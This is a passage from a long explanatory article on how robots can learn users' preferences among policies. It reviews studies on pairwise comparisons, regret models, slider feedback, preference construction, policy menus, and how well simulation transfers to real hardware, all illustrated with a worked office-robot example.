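where D is the utility of run A minus the utility of run B. If the runs are equally good, the person picks each half of the time. The larger the difference, the more reliably they pick the better one.

Suppose the office robot's user pays $1 a minute and $2 a room, and the computer knows this. It doesn't know the user's price for a bump, and considers $10 and $30 equally likely. It shows run A, which takes 10 minutes and includes one bump, and run B, which takes 30 minutes because the robot waits for everybody to leave the corridor. Run B has no bumps, and neither run enters a private room. Let utility be the cost with a minus sign, divided by $10. (Dividing by more than $10 would describe a person who answers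 less reliably.)

| Price of a bump | Cost of A | Cost of B | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $20 | $30 | 27% |
| $30 | $40 | $30 | 73% |

The user chooses B. The probability that a bump costs them $30 rises from 50% to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.27), or 73%. If they gave the same answer to a second, similar question, it would rise to 88%.

A single answer can determine which policy the user gets. P4 has a lower expected cost than P3 if the probability-weighted average of the possible bump prices is above $16. After the user chooses B, this average is about $24.60, so the computer picks P4. If the user had chosen A, the average would have been about $15.40, and the computer would have picked P3.

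### What happened, or how well the robot drove?

The calculation assumes that people compare what happened in each run. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this the partial return model, because it adds up the rewards within the clip. They propose that people instead judge how good the decisions were, given the situation the robot was in. Their measure is regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If nothing depends on chance, then in terms of cost

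regret = cost during the clip + lowest possible cost afterwards − lowest possible cost at the start

The original example of this difference uses a car near a brick wall, but an office robot can illustrate it too. In clip C, the robot speeds towards a colleague and can no longer avoid a collision when the clip ends. In clip D, the robot starts too close to a desk to avoid it, brushes against it and drives on safely. A bump costs $10, the rest of the trip costs $5, and the few seconds of the clip cost almost nothing.

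| | Clip C | Clip D |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible cost at the start | $5 | $15 |
| Cost during the clip | $0 | $10 |
| Lowest possible cost afterwards | $15 | $5 |
| Regret | $10 | $0 |

Summed reward favours C, which contains no bump. Regret favours D, as most viewers probably would.

Misinterpreting a choice can push the weights in the wrong direction. Suppose a user chooses D, and the computer again starts with equal probabilities for bump prices of $10 and $30. If it treats the choice as a comparison of summed rewards, the choice is evidence that bumps don't bother the user much, and the probability of the $30 price falls from 50% to 15%. If it treats the choice as a comparison of regret, the probability rises to 57%.

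If people compare clips by summed reward, their choices between clips of equal length also can't reveal a constant reward or penalty for each step, because it changes both sums by the same amount. Yet that constant can completely change which policy is best. Knox and colleagues give the example of a robot that loses a point for every step until it reaches its goal. If each step earned a point instead, the robot would do best never to arrive, but people comparing summed rewards would make the same choices between clips of equal length.

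The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk to find out which reading fits people better. The participants first practised driving a delivery van around a grid and learned the dollar value of each event, such as a gain of $50 for reaching the destination and a loss of $50 for hitting a sheep. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

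The regret model predicted people's answers better than the summed-reward model, but neither predicted individual answers well. The typical probability given to a person's actual answer, converted from the reported error scores, was about 57% for regret and 54% for summed reward, compared with 50% for guessing. With roughly 20 to 90 answers, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often, but with about 180 or more, both models always did. The researchers had collected a second batch of answers purely to improve the summed-reward model's results, and without that batch, its policies were worse than driving at random.

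Viewers may also be guessing what happens after the clip ends. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) therefore models a choice as depending on the rewards in the clip plus the person's own estimate of future rewards. A viewer who wrongly believes that the robot in clip C can still brake in time may prefer that clip without being any more tolerant of bumps. The regret model has a related weakness, which Knox and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that people recognise good decisions, but non-experts often don't know what else the robot could have done.

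### Teaching people to answer as the model expects

Researchers can try to influence people to choose the way a preference model assumes, rather than look for a model that fits how people already choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with a similar delivery game. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a machine on people's judgements.) All participants learned the same rewards, so any change in their answers came from how they applied those rewards.

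In the first experiment, 39 people saw each clip's summed reward, 43 saw its regret, and a control group of 42 saw only the clips. Participants' answers shifted towards the measure they saw, although nobody had told them to use it. In the second experiment, with ten people per group, the researchers taught participants to calculate one of the two measures. Answers again shifted towards the measure taught, but the groups also saw differently worded questions, so the training may not explain the whole effect.

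The training carried over to a new game, with a spaceship instead of a van, for summed reward but not for regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. Regret training also had less room to improve results, because untrained people already answered largely according to regret. Their answers support the 2022 finding, though the evidence comes from an overlapping team using similar games.

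Changing only the question had smaller effects. With nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers significantly towards summed reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect, perhaps because people were already judging the decisions. In a version where tunnels sent the van to random places, a question meant to draw attention to outcomes moved people towards judging decisions instead.

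These results are a problem for someone choosing a robot, because the same person with the same priorities can give different answers depending on a number shown beside the video or the wording of the question. Training participants helps the computer interpret their answers. But the participants already knew what every event was worth, so the experiments can't show whether training helps people express their own priorities.

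### How much better is it?

A forced choice doesn't show how much the user prefers one run over the other. When the user chose the 30-minute run over the one with a bump, they revealed at most that avoiding a bump matters more to them than saving 20 minutes. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) replaced the choice with a slider that runs from −1 (strongly prefer one run) through 0 (no preference) to 1 (strongly prefer the other).

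In their model, the slider's position is proportional to the difference in utility until the person pushes it all the way. If this user does so at a difference of $20, a slider halfway towards run B means that B is $10 better. Run B costs $30, so run A must cost $40 and a bump $30. With a perfectly accurate slider, one answer would therefore give the price of a bump. In practice, the difference at which a person pushes the slider all the way is unknown, so the computer has to estimate it along with the weights.

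The slider measures strength of preference, not confidence. A person may be certain that one run is slightly better, or have a strong preference that depends on whether the robot touched somebody, which they couldn't quite see. In the logistic model, people make more mistakes when their preference is weaker. Wilde and colleagues instead add random error of the same typical size to every slider position. The person can't separately report being unsure, so if a confused viewer leaves the slider in the middle, the computer treats that as evidence that the two runs are about equally good.

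That error was large in the user studies, where the researchers set its standard deviation to 0.35 after a pilot. With that much error, someone whose true preference was 0.3 would put the slider on the wrong side of the middle about 16% of the time. The researchers take the high standard deviation as a sign that their model of users may be inaccurate.

Eighteen people, and then another 14, tested the slider online. They watched pairs of videos of a robot arm serving a drink and trained it to suit their own tastes, such as which drink to bring and whether to carry it over a pan. They gave ten answers with the slider and ten with a comparison method, in which they chose one of the two videos or answered "about equal". After using each method, they rated the trajectory the computer had chosen for them.

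The slider let the computer predict people's later answers significantly better than the choice did. But in the main analysis those answers were also slider positions, which may have favoured the slider. People's ratings of the final trajectory did not differ significantly between the methods. People found the choice slightly easier than the slider and no less expressive.

More precise weights may not have changed the result much. In the researchers' driving simulations, 20 answers of the simpler kind already led to a trajectory with 97% of the best possible reward, and the slider raised this to 100%. The slider is most useful when a small change in the weights would give the robot a noticeably different policy.

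### What viewers overlook

None of these methods can recover a preference about something the viewer didn't notice. *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024) began with a study in which 12 people compared 36 pairs of videos of a simulated robot arm moving a can from a table to a bin. One participant missed a light collision between the can and the table. Others couldn't judge how much power the arm used, or whether a path was unusually long, because they didn't know what was normal. Contact force wasn't visible. Several people found the work tiring, and one called it "incredibly tedious".

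The researchers then built an interface, also called FARPLS, that marks key frames such as collisions, the can's highest point and the moment of pick-up. Clicking a marker replays that part of the video. Charts show where a run is unusual compared with the others. The system starts with pairs that differ clearly, and encourages people or suggests a break depending on how consistently they have answered.

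Forty-two people took part in the main study, half using FARPLS and half using an ordinary interface that showed two videos side by side. Each person compared 105 different pairs of trajectories and saw ten pairs a second time.

| | Ordinary interface | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to a repeated pair | 79% | 89% |
| Total time | 22.5 minutes | 31.3 minutes |
| Mental effort (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 3.00 |
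| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.81 | 5.29 |

The differences in consistency and time were statistically significant, but those in effort and confidence were not. So people worked 39% longer without finding the task more demanding. FARPLS users also said the system helped them more in identifying important features, but both groups were equally unsure whether they had overlooked details.

We can't attribute the whole improvement to the key frames, because the order of the pairs, the charts and the messages changed too. The messages in particular may have encouraged people to remember their earlier choices, because they appeared after each repeated pair and depended on whether the person had given the same answer.

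Consistent choices can also be inaccurate. A person who always picks the faster arm is consistent, even if they missed collisions they would have cared about. Lyu and colleagues found that people gave more consistent answers, but participants used their own preferences, so there were no correct answers to compare them with. Consistency is necessary for learning someone's weights but doesn't prove that the weights are right.

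### Comparing groups of runs

Users can also give more information with each answer by comparing whole groups of trajectories. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that arranges short videos of a simulated robot in a circular chart, with similar movements next to each other. The user selects two groups and says which is closer to the behaviour they want. The computer turns this answer into several pairwise comparisons. For example, comparing a group of eight with a group of five produces eight pairs. Some of these pairs may be wrong, since the preferred group can contain a poor run.

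The paper's best-known figure, a 69.34% improvement in the final policies, comes from simulated decision makers, not people. These programs judged movements in six simulated tasks by the true reward plus some random error. The program for the new interface also used the true rewards to decide which groups to compare. The percentage appears to be a gap on a rescaled score, not a 69% larger reward, because the reported gaps between the three methods add up exactly (41.3 + 28.04 = 69.34). When the researchers gave each method the same number of pairwise answers, the new interface's advantage over ordinary pairs was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

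Ten people who used reinforcement learning in their work taught a one-legged robot to hop, spending 21 minutes giving feedback with each interface. The researchers told them to look for movement to the right, with height as a tiebreaker. Group comparisons produced 86.7% more pairwise answers in the same time, with an error rate of 10.8% instead of 12.8%. The average reward of the resulting policies was 1,043, compared with 648, but Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim that this difference is statistically significant with so few people. Participants rated the group interface as more efficient but harder to use.

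The study therefore provides little evidence about non-experts, who might struggle with the chart, and none about people applying their own preferences. The extra answers also come partly from counting one judgement about two groups as several.

### A better run can come from a worse policy

A person can prefer one policy's run and still be better off with the other policy. Suppose a user pays $1 a minute and $30 a bump. P3 always takes 10 minutes and has one bump in 30% of runs, while P4 always takes 14 minutes and has one bump in 5%, so P4 is cheaper on average ($15.50 a run against $19). If the user compares one random run of each, P4's run is better only when P3 bumps into something and P4 doesn't, which happens in 0.30 × 0.95, or 28.5%, of pairs. In the other 71.5%, P3's run is better, and the user is right to choose it. A designer who counted these choices as votes for policies would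 give the user P3.

The designer can avoid this mistake by using the answers to estimate the price of a bump and then comparing the policies' averages. But the runs have to be informative enough. For anyone who would pay more than $4 to avoid a bump, the order from best to worst is always:

1. 10 minutes without a bump
2. 14 minutes without a bump
3. 10 minutes with a bump
4. 14 minutes with a bump

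If they made no mistakes, someone with a price of $10 and someone with a price of $30 would therefore give identical answers, even though the first should get P3 and the second P4. Knox and colleagues prove the general point with a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10, but people who compare results will prefer winning to the safe action, and the safe action to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11.

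In the logistic model, mistakes supply the missing information, because a person who prices a bump at $10 will choose the run with a bump more often than a person who prices it at $30. Asking a question on which the two would disagree, such as the earlier one about a 30-minute run, is more efficient. The weighted sets of runs that Shao and colleagues proposed are another option, because they let a person compare whole policies.

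Even a well-chosen pair reveals only how much the user values the objectives that the computer already measures. Suppose a user prefers the 30-minute run because the robot was quiet. If the computer has no measure of noise, it will attribute the choice to fewer bumps, and may give the user a robot that bumps into things less but is just as loud.

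## Do people know what they want before they see the alternatives?

Methods that learn from pairs of runs assume that the user already has a number for how bad a bump is, and that the computer only needs to find it. But an office worker who has never shared a corridor with a robot may have no such number until somebody asks. Psychologists use the term preference construction for the idea that people partly form their preferences while choosing.

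The two views lead to different predictions about a person choosing among the office robot's policies:

| | The preference already exists | The preference partly forms during the choice |
|---|---|---|
| The user sees P1 first, or P4 first | Same choice either way, apart from slips | The first policies become the standard for judging the rest |
| The search starts from P3, or from P4 | The user ends up with the same policy | The user tends to stay near the start |
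| The user answers the same questions again | Answers vary at random around one preference | Early answers shift and later ones settle |

A change of mind supports the second view only if the person has learned nothing new about the policies in the meantime.

### People who relaxed their own rules

In *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2020), 31 people wrote traffic rules for a transport robot in a simulated factory by drawing roads, areas to avoid and speed limits on a map. They could make as many rules as they liked, and the median was 21.

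The software then showed each participant up to 20 pairs of routes. One route in each pair was the best so far, starting with one that strictly followed the rules. The other usually broke some rules and saved time. The participant saw both travel times and a list of the broken rules, then picked a route.

Each choice limits how much a rule can be worth to the user. For example, an office worker might ban the delivery robot from private rooms but then choose P2 over P3. If they value a minute at $1, keeping the robot out of a private room is worth at most $1 to them.

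All but one participant accepted at least one alternative, and on average people chose the alternative in 44% of comparisons. Under the original rules, the robot's trips took 81% longer than with no rules. After the comparisons, they took 55% longer than with no rules, or about 14% less time than under the original rules. People's rules also became more alike in how much they slowed the robot. The standard deviation of the ratio between trip times with and without rules fell from 0.43 to 0.22.

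### Did they learn, or did the options persuade them?

Wilde and colleagues conclude that people hadn't realised how much their rules would lengthen trips. Some of the evidence supports this. Almost half of the participants wanted to edit their rules during the comparisons, as people might after discovering an unexpected consequence. Ten participants had used the system once before. Their first rules varied less in their effect on trip times than those of the 21 newcomers, and they gained less from the comparisons. Perhaps they had already learned how much rules can lengthen trips, but the groups weren't randomly assigned and may have differed in other ways.

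The 14% itself is weak evidence of learning, because the method was likely to produce faster trips whatever people were thinking. It started from the strictest reading of the rules, and later answers could only relax them. When choosing which trip to ask about, it also favoured the one where the alternative would save the most time. A participant who clicked at random would have accepted about half of the alternatives and would probably have ended up with a faster robot too. (People did not simply click at random. Some explained that they had rejected a route because it broke an important rule along with a minor one.)

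The narrowing has a similar explanation. Trips can't take less time than they do with no rules, so people with the most restrictive rules could shorten their trips the most. Wilde and colleagues report a correlation of −0.88 between a person's initial trip-time ratio and how much it changed, and infer that the people with the least efficient rules benefited most. But this correlation adds almost nothing to the fact that the spread shrank, because with standard deviations of 0.43 before and 0.22 after, it would be about −0.89 even if people's initial and final ratios were uncorrelated.

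The display may also have persuaded people. Time was the only benefit it put a number on, and people saw it up to 20 times. The revised rules also gave the robot more freedom to choose its route, which made its movements less predictable. Wilde and colleagues measured this, but the display didn't show it. A factory worker who cares about knowing where the robot will go might have chosen differently if it had.

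The study shows that people will give up some of their own rules when they see how much time those rules add, but it can't tell whether they learned something or were persuaded. A follow-up could start half of the participants from their strictest rules and the other half from no rules, and continue until no useful questions remain. After only 20 questions, the two groups could end up with different rules even if their preferences were identical, because the method assumes the strictest rules that fit the answers so far. The follow-up could also ask people to write rules for a new building a week later. If they had learned something general about how much time rules add, they should write looser ones without prompting.

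### Moving a robot's arm, then choosing how it moves

A more recent study, *Automatic Estimation and Evaluation of Multi-Objective Human Preferences for Learning from Demonstration* (Hertel, Nguyen, Cabrera and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap between what people first specify and what they later choose. Participants showed a robot arm how to do household tasks, such as putting a dish in a dishwasher and closing the door. The robot can reproduce a demonstration in many ways, some smoother and others closer to the original movement, so there is a Pareto set of reproductions.

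In a first study, 10 people chose from a limited number of options. The researchers used this study to check whether they had chosen the right objectives and whether it made sense to offer options from the Pareto front. Another 20 people then used an interface to explore the possibilities for several tasks, while the robot tried to learn their preferences and reuse them on the next task.

Preferences differed between people and between tasks, particularly in how smooth the movement should be. According to a news release from ELSP, the publisher, people wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they had when demonstrating the tasks.

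This is a problem for methods that treat a demonstration as a statement of preference, but it doesn't show that people formed the preference during the study. They may have wanted smooth movement all along and been unable to produce it by hand, or they may have started to care about smoothness only when they saw it. The differences between tasks are equally ambiguous, since a person can have a settled view that plates need gentler handling than doors. The tasks were also short and involved only an arm, so the findings may not apply to preferences about a robot that drives around an office all day.

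### The path through the options

According to *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026), Korhonen and Wallenius drew on practical experience and experiments with people in *Behavioral Issues in MCDM* (1997), their work on multiple-criteria decision making. They reported that decision makers return to discarded options, make mistakes, and gradually learn preferences that were neither known nor fixed at the start. People also tend to stop after a few rounds, perhaps because they are satisfied or tired, or because losses affect them more than gains. Their choice may depend on where they started and which options they considered along the way.

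Sensitivity to losses is enough to produce a starting-point effect. Take the user who pays $1 a minute and $10 a bump, and suppose that any loss feels twice as large as an equal gain:

- If the robot starts with P3, switching to P4 avoids 0.25 bumps, a gain of $2.50. It also adds four minutes, a $4 loss that feels like $8. The user keeps P3.
- If the robot starts with P4, switching to P3 saves four minutes, a gain of $4. It also adds 0.25 bumps, a $2.50 loss that feels like $5. The user keeps P4.

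The same person would therefore keep whichever policy came first, even with perfect information about both. P4 costs them $1.50 more per delivery than P3. The person's prices never changed, so a starting-point effect doesn't by itself prove that people form their preferences while choosing.

A starting point can also act as an anchor, a first value that people don't move far enough away from. In a laboratory study, Buchanan and Corner reported that the starting solution could influence the final one (*The Effects of Anchoring in Interactive MCDM Solution Methods*, 1997). A robot's factory setting might anchor people in the same way.

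One remedy is to start from a point that nobody would want to keep. Ceyhan describes NAUTILUS, a method that begins with poor results on the objectives and lets the user steer towards the Pareto front, with the values improving until trade-offs become unavoidable. For the office robot, it could begin at 14 minutes, 0.8 bumps and two private rooms, the worst value in each column. Moving from there to any of the four policies makes nothing worse, so the user doesn't have to accept a loss. But there may be no policy with exactly those results to simulate, so this approach suits tables better than simulated runs.

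Designers can also make it easier for people to reconsider. In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024), people ranked the ways a robot arm handed them objects and the gestures a small robot used to express emotions. Pilot participants asked for a way to refer back to movements they had seen, so the researchers added a box for this to the interface. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* describes a system that looks for valuable options outside the region suggested by the user's answers so far. In the office, such a system might suggest P2 to someone who had compared only P3 and P4.

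### Asking for a policy in ordinary language

ParetoChat is Ceyhan's response to these problems. A user types a request such as "find a solution between 2 and 3". A language model turns the request into weights or a priority order, and separate optimisation software computes a new solution. The user can save solutions, return to old ones and see how the system interpreted each request.

Ceyhan compared ParetoChat with two established interactive methods, but a language model played the user. A hidden formula scored each final choice by its shortfall from the best option, as a share of the gap between the best and worst options. For the user who pays $10 a bump and $2 a room, the office policies cost between $13 and $18, so choosing P4 at $14.50 would be a shortfall of 30%.

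On a packing problem with three objectives and simple weighted-sum scoring, the simulated user looked at about 6 solutions with ParetoChat and 18 with each of the two established methods. The average shortfall was 4.2% with ParetoChat, and 6.4% and 1.6% with the established methods. ParetoChat led to the best option in only one of 30 runs. When Ceyhan told the simulated user to try at least 15 times, the number of such runs rose to nine and the shortfall fell to 1.7%. Korhonen and Wallenius observed people stopping after a few rounds, and people who do so would miss much of this improvement.

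The scoring formula stayed the same throughout each simulated session, so these simulations don't show whether ParetoChat helps people whose preferences are still forming. Ceyhan presents the formulas as benchmarks that don't capture everything a person might consider.

In a food delivery application, the user asked three times for the lowest possible delivery delay. Each time, the system gave delay a large weight instead of absolute priority. It changed its approach only when the user named the technical method, which a non-expert would be unlikely to know. Seeing the weights on the screen helps only if the user can tell that they are wrong.

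### How many policies should people see?

Showing people the whole set would make their choice depend less on the path they took to it, but a long list may discourage them. In the best-known experiment on choice overload, *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), Iyengar and Lepper set up a jam-tasting table in a shop. Of the customers who stopped, 30% bought jam when the table held 6 kinds, compared with 3% when it held 24.

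Two later meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, differ on how general this effect is. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of almost zero, although results varied widely. *Choice Overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) analysed 99 results from 7,202 participants and did find an overall effect after accounting for four factors: the complexity of the options, the difficulty of the task, people's goals, and their uncertainty about their preferences.

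By the second analysis, choosing a robot policy seems likely to cause overload, because the options are complicated and a newcomer's preferences are uncertain. But neither analysis gives a safe number of policies to offer. Experiments on overload have mostly used everyday products. Many measured whether people bought something or felt satisfied, but an office worker could be satisfied with a short menu that leaves out the policy they would have liked best.

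Designers can limit how much a user loses by choosing from a short menu of policies. In *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems*, Botros, Sadeghi and colleagues (2022) look for a small set of policies that keeps the worst possible loss low. The loss is how much worse the best policy on the menu is for a user than the best policy available anywhere. Grouping similar policies also shortens a menu, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on this loss.

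With four policies, one can calculate the worst case directly. Assume that a minute costs every user $1, a bump costs from $0 to $30, and a private room costs from $0 to $5.

| Policy left out | Largest possible loss per delivery | A user who would lose that much |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | $2.00 | Bumps and rooms cost nothing |
| P2 | $2.00 | A bump costs $10 and rooms cost nothing |
| P3 | $4.00 | Bumps cost nothing and a room costs $5 |
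| P4 | $3.50 | A bump costs $30 and a room costs $2 |

The designer can therefore leave out either P1 or P2 and promise that nobody in this range will lose more than $2 per delivery. Leaving out P3 would raise that limit to $4.

This check requires the complete set, which may take too long to compute. The algorithm from Botros and colleagues builds the menu one policy at a time and calculates a limit on the loss as it goes. To keep the example simple, fix the price of a room at 50 cents, so that only the price of a bump varies:

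1. The algorithm finds the best policy at each end of the range. P1 is best when a bump costs nothing, at a total of $7, and P4 is best when a bump costs $30, at $15.50.
2. It finds the bump price at which these two policies cost the same. At about $9.33, both cost $14.47.
3. It draws a straight line between the two best costs, $7 and $15.50. The lowest available cost can never fall below this line, because each policy's cost is a straight line in the bump price, and the lowest of several straight lines can only bend downwards. At $9.33, the line is at $9.64, so the loss from offering only P1 and P4 is at most $14.47 − $9.64, or about $4.82.
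4. It computes the best policy at that price, which is P2 at $11.80, and adds it to the menu. The real loss at this point was $2.67, well under the limit.
5. It repeats the process on either side of $9.33. With P1, P2 and P4 on the menu, the limit falls to $1.29.

In this case the real loss is already zero, because P3 is never the cheapest when a room costs 50 cents. But the guarantee covers only the prices included in the search. Someone who pays $10 a bump and $2 a room would lose $1.50 per delivery without P3.

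Botros and colleagues tested the method on simulated vehicle paths with three objectives. When they added three paths to the best one for each objective, the results were a median of 8% worse than the best possible. Spreading the weights evenly gave results a median of 16% worse, even with ten added paths. They also used the sets to learn the preferences of simulated users, and learning was slightly slower with larger sets. The tests involved no people, and the simulated users never made a mistake.

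The method needs exact solutions, and it relies on weighted sums, so it can't find the earlier policy with 13 minutes and 0.2 bumps. Its guarantee also assumes that users have fixed weights and choose the policy with the lowest weighted sum among those shown. If people partly form their preferences while looking at the options, the options shown may change those weights. An office worker who sees P2 and P4 but not P3 would think that keeping the robot out of private rooms takes six extra minutes, when it could take two, and might decide that privacy isn't worth the wait.

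## Does a choice made from simulation hold for the physical robot?

An office that picks P3 from simulated runs may not prefer it on the physical robot, for two reasons. The robot may behave differently from its simulation, or people may feel differently about the same behavior once the robot is driving past their chairs. A more accurate simulator would help with only the first problem.

An inaccurate simulator can still lead to the right choice, and its errors matter most when they make one policy look better relative to the others. For the user who pays $1 a minute, $10 a bump and $2 a room, P3 is cheapest at $13. If the real building adds 0.2 bumps to every policy, each one costs $2 more and P3 is still cheapest. If the building multiplies every bump rate by the same factor, P3 stays cheapest until that factor reaches 1.6, when P4 becomes cheaper. But if the simulator is wrong only about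 P3, perhaps because its simulated colleagues never step back without looking, a rise from 0.3 to 0.45 bumps is enough to make P4 the better choice.

### Jitter and weaving

In *AMOR*, Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025) trained one neural network to make a robot imitate recorded human movements. The network takes the weights of seven objectives as an input, so a user can change the weights after training and get a different policy immediately. Six of the objectives concern how well the robot matches the recording, and the seventh is smoothness.

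With equal weights, a two-legged robot danced on the spot, but its joints jittered much more than in simulation. The evidence is a set of curves for three joints of the right leg, with no number for the amount of jitter. With a higher weight on smoothness, the joints jittered less and the real robot moved more like the simulated one.

A person choosing from simulated runs would probably have chosen too little smoothness here. In simulation, extra smoothness makes the robot follow the recording less closely, and there is less jitter for it to remove, so it seems less useful than it is on the real robot. Alegre and colleagues say that smoothness typically needs a much higher weight on hardware than in simulation. They also recommend listening to the motors in their video to appreciate the difference, which a person couldn't hear in a silent simulation.

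Specialists tuned the weights for a harder movement, a double pirouette, on the physical robot. The movement needed a high weight on velocity at the start, to build up enough spin, and more weight on smoothness towards the end. The tuning took about a day, compared with five days to train the network.

Steering a policy by changing its weights can also work less well on the physical robot. In *Learning Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation with Demonstrations*, De Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz (2024) trained a wheeled robot to drive past a person on the way to a goal. The weights set how strongly the robot favoured keeping away from the person, arriving quickly, and copying a demonstrated path that circles the person. In simulation, the robot reached the goal without a collision in every test run. With all the weight on keeping away, its closest distance to the person averaged 1.18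 metres.

The researchers then put the same policy on two physical robots. At the maximum distance setting, the robot model they had simulated in training swung from side to side, which they attribute to slight oversteering. The other model drove closer to an obstacle and wobbled just before the goal. Someone who asks a robot to keep its distance presumably wants to feel at ease, and a weaving robot might not put them at ease. The experiment had no human judges, so it didn't test whether the weaving would have bothered anyone.

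### Does a setting do what its name suggests?

*PROMO* (Mousa, Rachman and colleagues, 2026) argues that controlling a robot by setting weights requires both a good Pareto front and behaviour that changes predictably with the weights. Its four-legged robot has three objectives: tracking (following movement commands), stability (keeping the body level and steady) and efficiency (saving energy and effort). As with the dancing robot, one network takes the weights as an input.

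They simulated 100 combinations of weights, 33 of which led to dominated policies. They measured predictability by the rank correlation between each objective's weight and its result. This correlation is 1 if a higher weight always goes with a better result, and it was 0.77 for tracking, 0.83 for stability and 0.93 for efficiency.

Predictability and a broad Pareto front can pull in different directions. Training a walking robot usually requires extra rewards for a workable gait, such as using all four feet evenly. Mousa and colleagues compared four ways of handling these rewards:

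| Gait rewards | Breadth of the front (hypervolume) | Predictability | Runs with a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, outside the user's control | 0.69 | 0.74 | 6.0% |
| Removed | 0.91 | 0.64 | 13.1% |
| Merged into the three objectives | 0.63 | 0.70 | 16.5% |
| Offered as a fourth objective | 0.51 | 0.45 | 21.8% |

The version without gait rewards had by far the broadest front, but it fell more than twice as often as the first version and didn't walk viably when the weights strongly favoured efficiency. The researchers saw a similar trade-off when they pushed the network to vary its behaviour more with the weights. The strongest push raised the hypervolume from 0.56 to 0.85 but lowered predictability from 0.80 to 0.48.

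They then tested the first version on a real robot, a Unitree Go2, without further training. In one of three tests the robot received exactly the same recorded commands at every setting. These are the averages of five runs per setting, and lower is better in every column:

| Setting | Position error | Velocity error | Energy per metre | Largest tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.53 m | 0.44 m/s | 125 J | 11° |
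| Tracking | 0.41 m | 0.49 m/s | 170 J | 16° |
| Stability | 0.54 m | 0.43 m/s | 132 J | 9° |
| Efficiency | 0.62 m | 0.44 m/s | 102 J | 11° |

The robot stayed closest to its intended position with the tracking setting, tilted least with the stability setting, and used the least energy with the efficiency setting. This pattern held in eight of the nine comparisons across all three tests. The exception was fast driving, where the robot stayed closer to its intended position with the stability setting than with the tracking setting.

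The abstract reports larger improvements over the balanced setting, of up to 30.4% in energy use, 38.7% in position error and 59.0% in tilt. All three come from the tests in which a person steered the robot with a joystick, so the commands could differ between settings. With identical commands, the improvements were 17.9%, 24.2% and 19.4%.

During training, the tracking objective rewarded the robot for matching the commanded velocity, but on the real robot the tracking setting had a larger velocity error than the balanced one in all three tests. The error was 11% larger with identical commands and 72% larger in fast driving. A user who turned up tracking to make the robot keep to the requested speed would have made its speed less accurate. Mousa and colleagues suggest that the robot corrects its course more aggressively at this setting, which reduces its position drift over time but makes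 its velocity less accurate from moment to moment.

With five runs per setting, the researchers don't claim statistical significance. They also scored the simulated robot in reward points and the real one in metres and joules, so the results give some evidence of whether the settings ranked in the same order on hardware, but not of how accurate the simulated values were.

A person who picks from a finished menu of policies sees each policy's results, so it matters less whether they can predict what a weight will do. But the choice depends on those results being right, and most proposals for such menus get them from a simulator.

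### Watching a robot and sitting in front of it

Testing whether people judge the same behaviour differently in person requires a display that shows the robot's real movements. Woods, Walters and colleagues ran a pilot study of this kind in 2006, reported in *Comparing Human Robot Interaction Scenarios Using Live and Video Based Methods*. Fifteen staff and students at the University of Hertfordshire sat in a mock living room while a robot brought them a television remote control from the front, the left and the right. They also watched videos of the same robot approaching an actor in the same chair. The videos switched between a view of the room and the view from the chair. About half of the participants met the robot first, and the rest watched the videos first.

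The researchers report how many people gave the same answer in both formats. Some agreement would occur even if a person's two answers had nothing to do with each other, and their counts allow a rough estimate of how much:

| Judgement | Same answer live and on video | Expected from unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's speed (too slow, about right, too fast) | 87% | 47% |
| Least favourite direction | 85% | 74% |
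| Favourite direction | 57% | 44% |

Fourteen people named a favourite direction in both formats. In each format, one chose the front, six the left and seven the right. If each person's two answers were unrelated, the expected share of matches would be (1² + 6² + 7²) / 14², or 44%.

Video conveyed the robot's speed well. Nearly everybody disliked the frontal approach, so the 85% agreement on the least favourite direction is less impressive than it looks. A person's favourite direction on video was a poor predictor of their favourite in the room. Six of the fourteen people changed their favourite, although the group totals were exactly the same in both formats. A robot manufacturer could therefore have relied on the videos to find the most popular direction, but they were less reliable for a person choosing for themselves.

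Woods and colleagues found no significant difference between the formats, but their test measures only a shift in the group's answers, so it can't detect individual changes that cancel out. They attribute these changes to weak preferences between left and right, which is plausible, since four of the six people switched between those two. Separating the effect of video from ordinary indecision would require knowing how many people change their favourite between two live sessions.

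Distance was harder to judge from video than speed. People's video ratings of whether the robot stopped too close, too far away or about right matched their live ratings in 60% of cases for the left approach, 66% for the front and 80% for the right. When the robot approached from the front, some people found that it stopped too far away because they had stretched out their legs and it halted at their feet, where they couldn't reach the remote control. A video of an actor couldn't have shown them this problem, because it depended on how they sat.

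The same group later compared the two formats in a larger trial with 42 people in a rented flat, where a robot brought them a snack. Comfort ratings were again similar live and on video, which supports the pilot's result. But efficiency ratings differed between the formats when people sat at a table. On video, they rated approaches from the front as more efficient than approaches from behind, while in person they made no such distinction.

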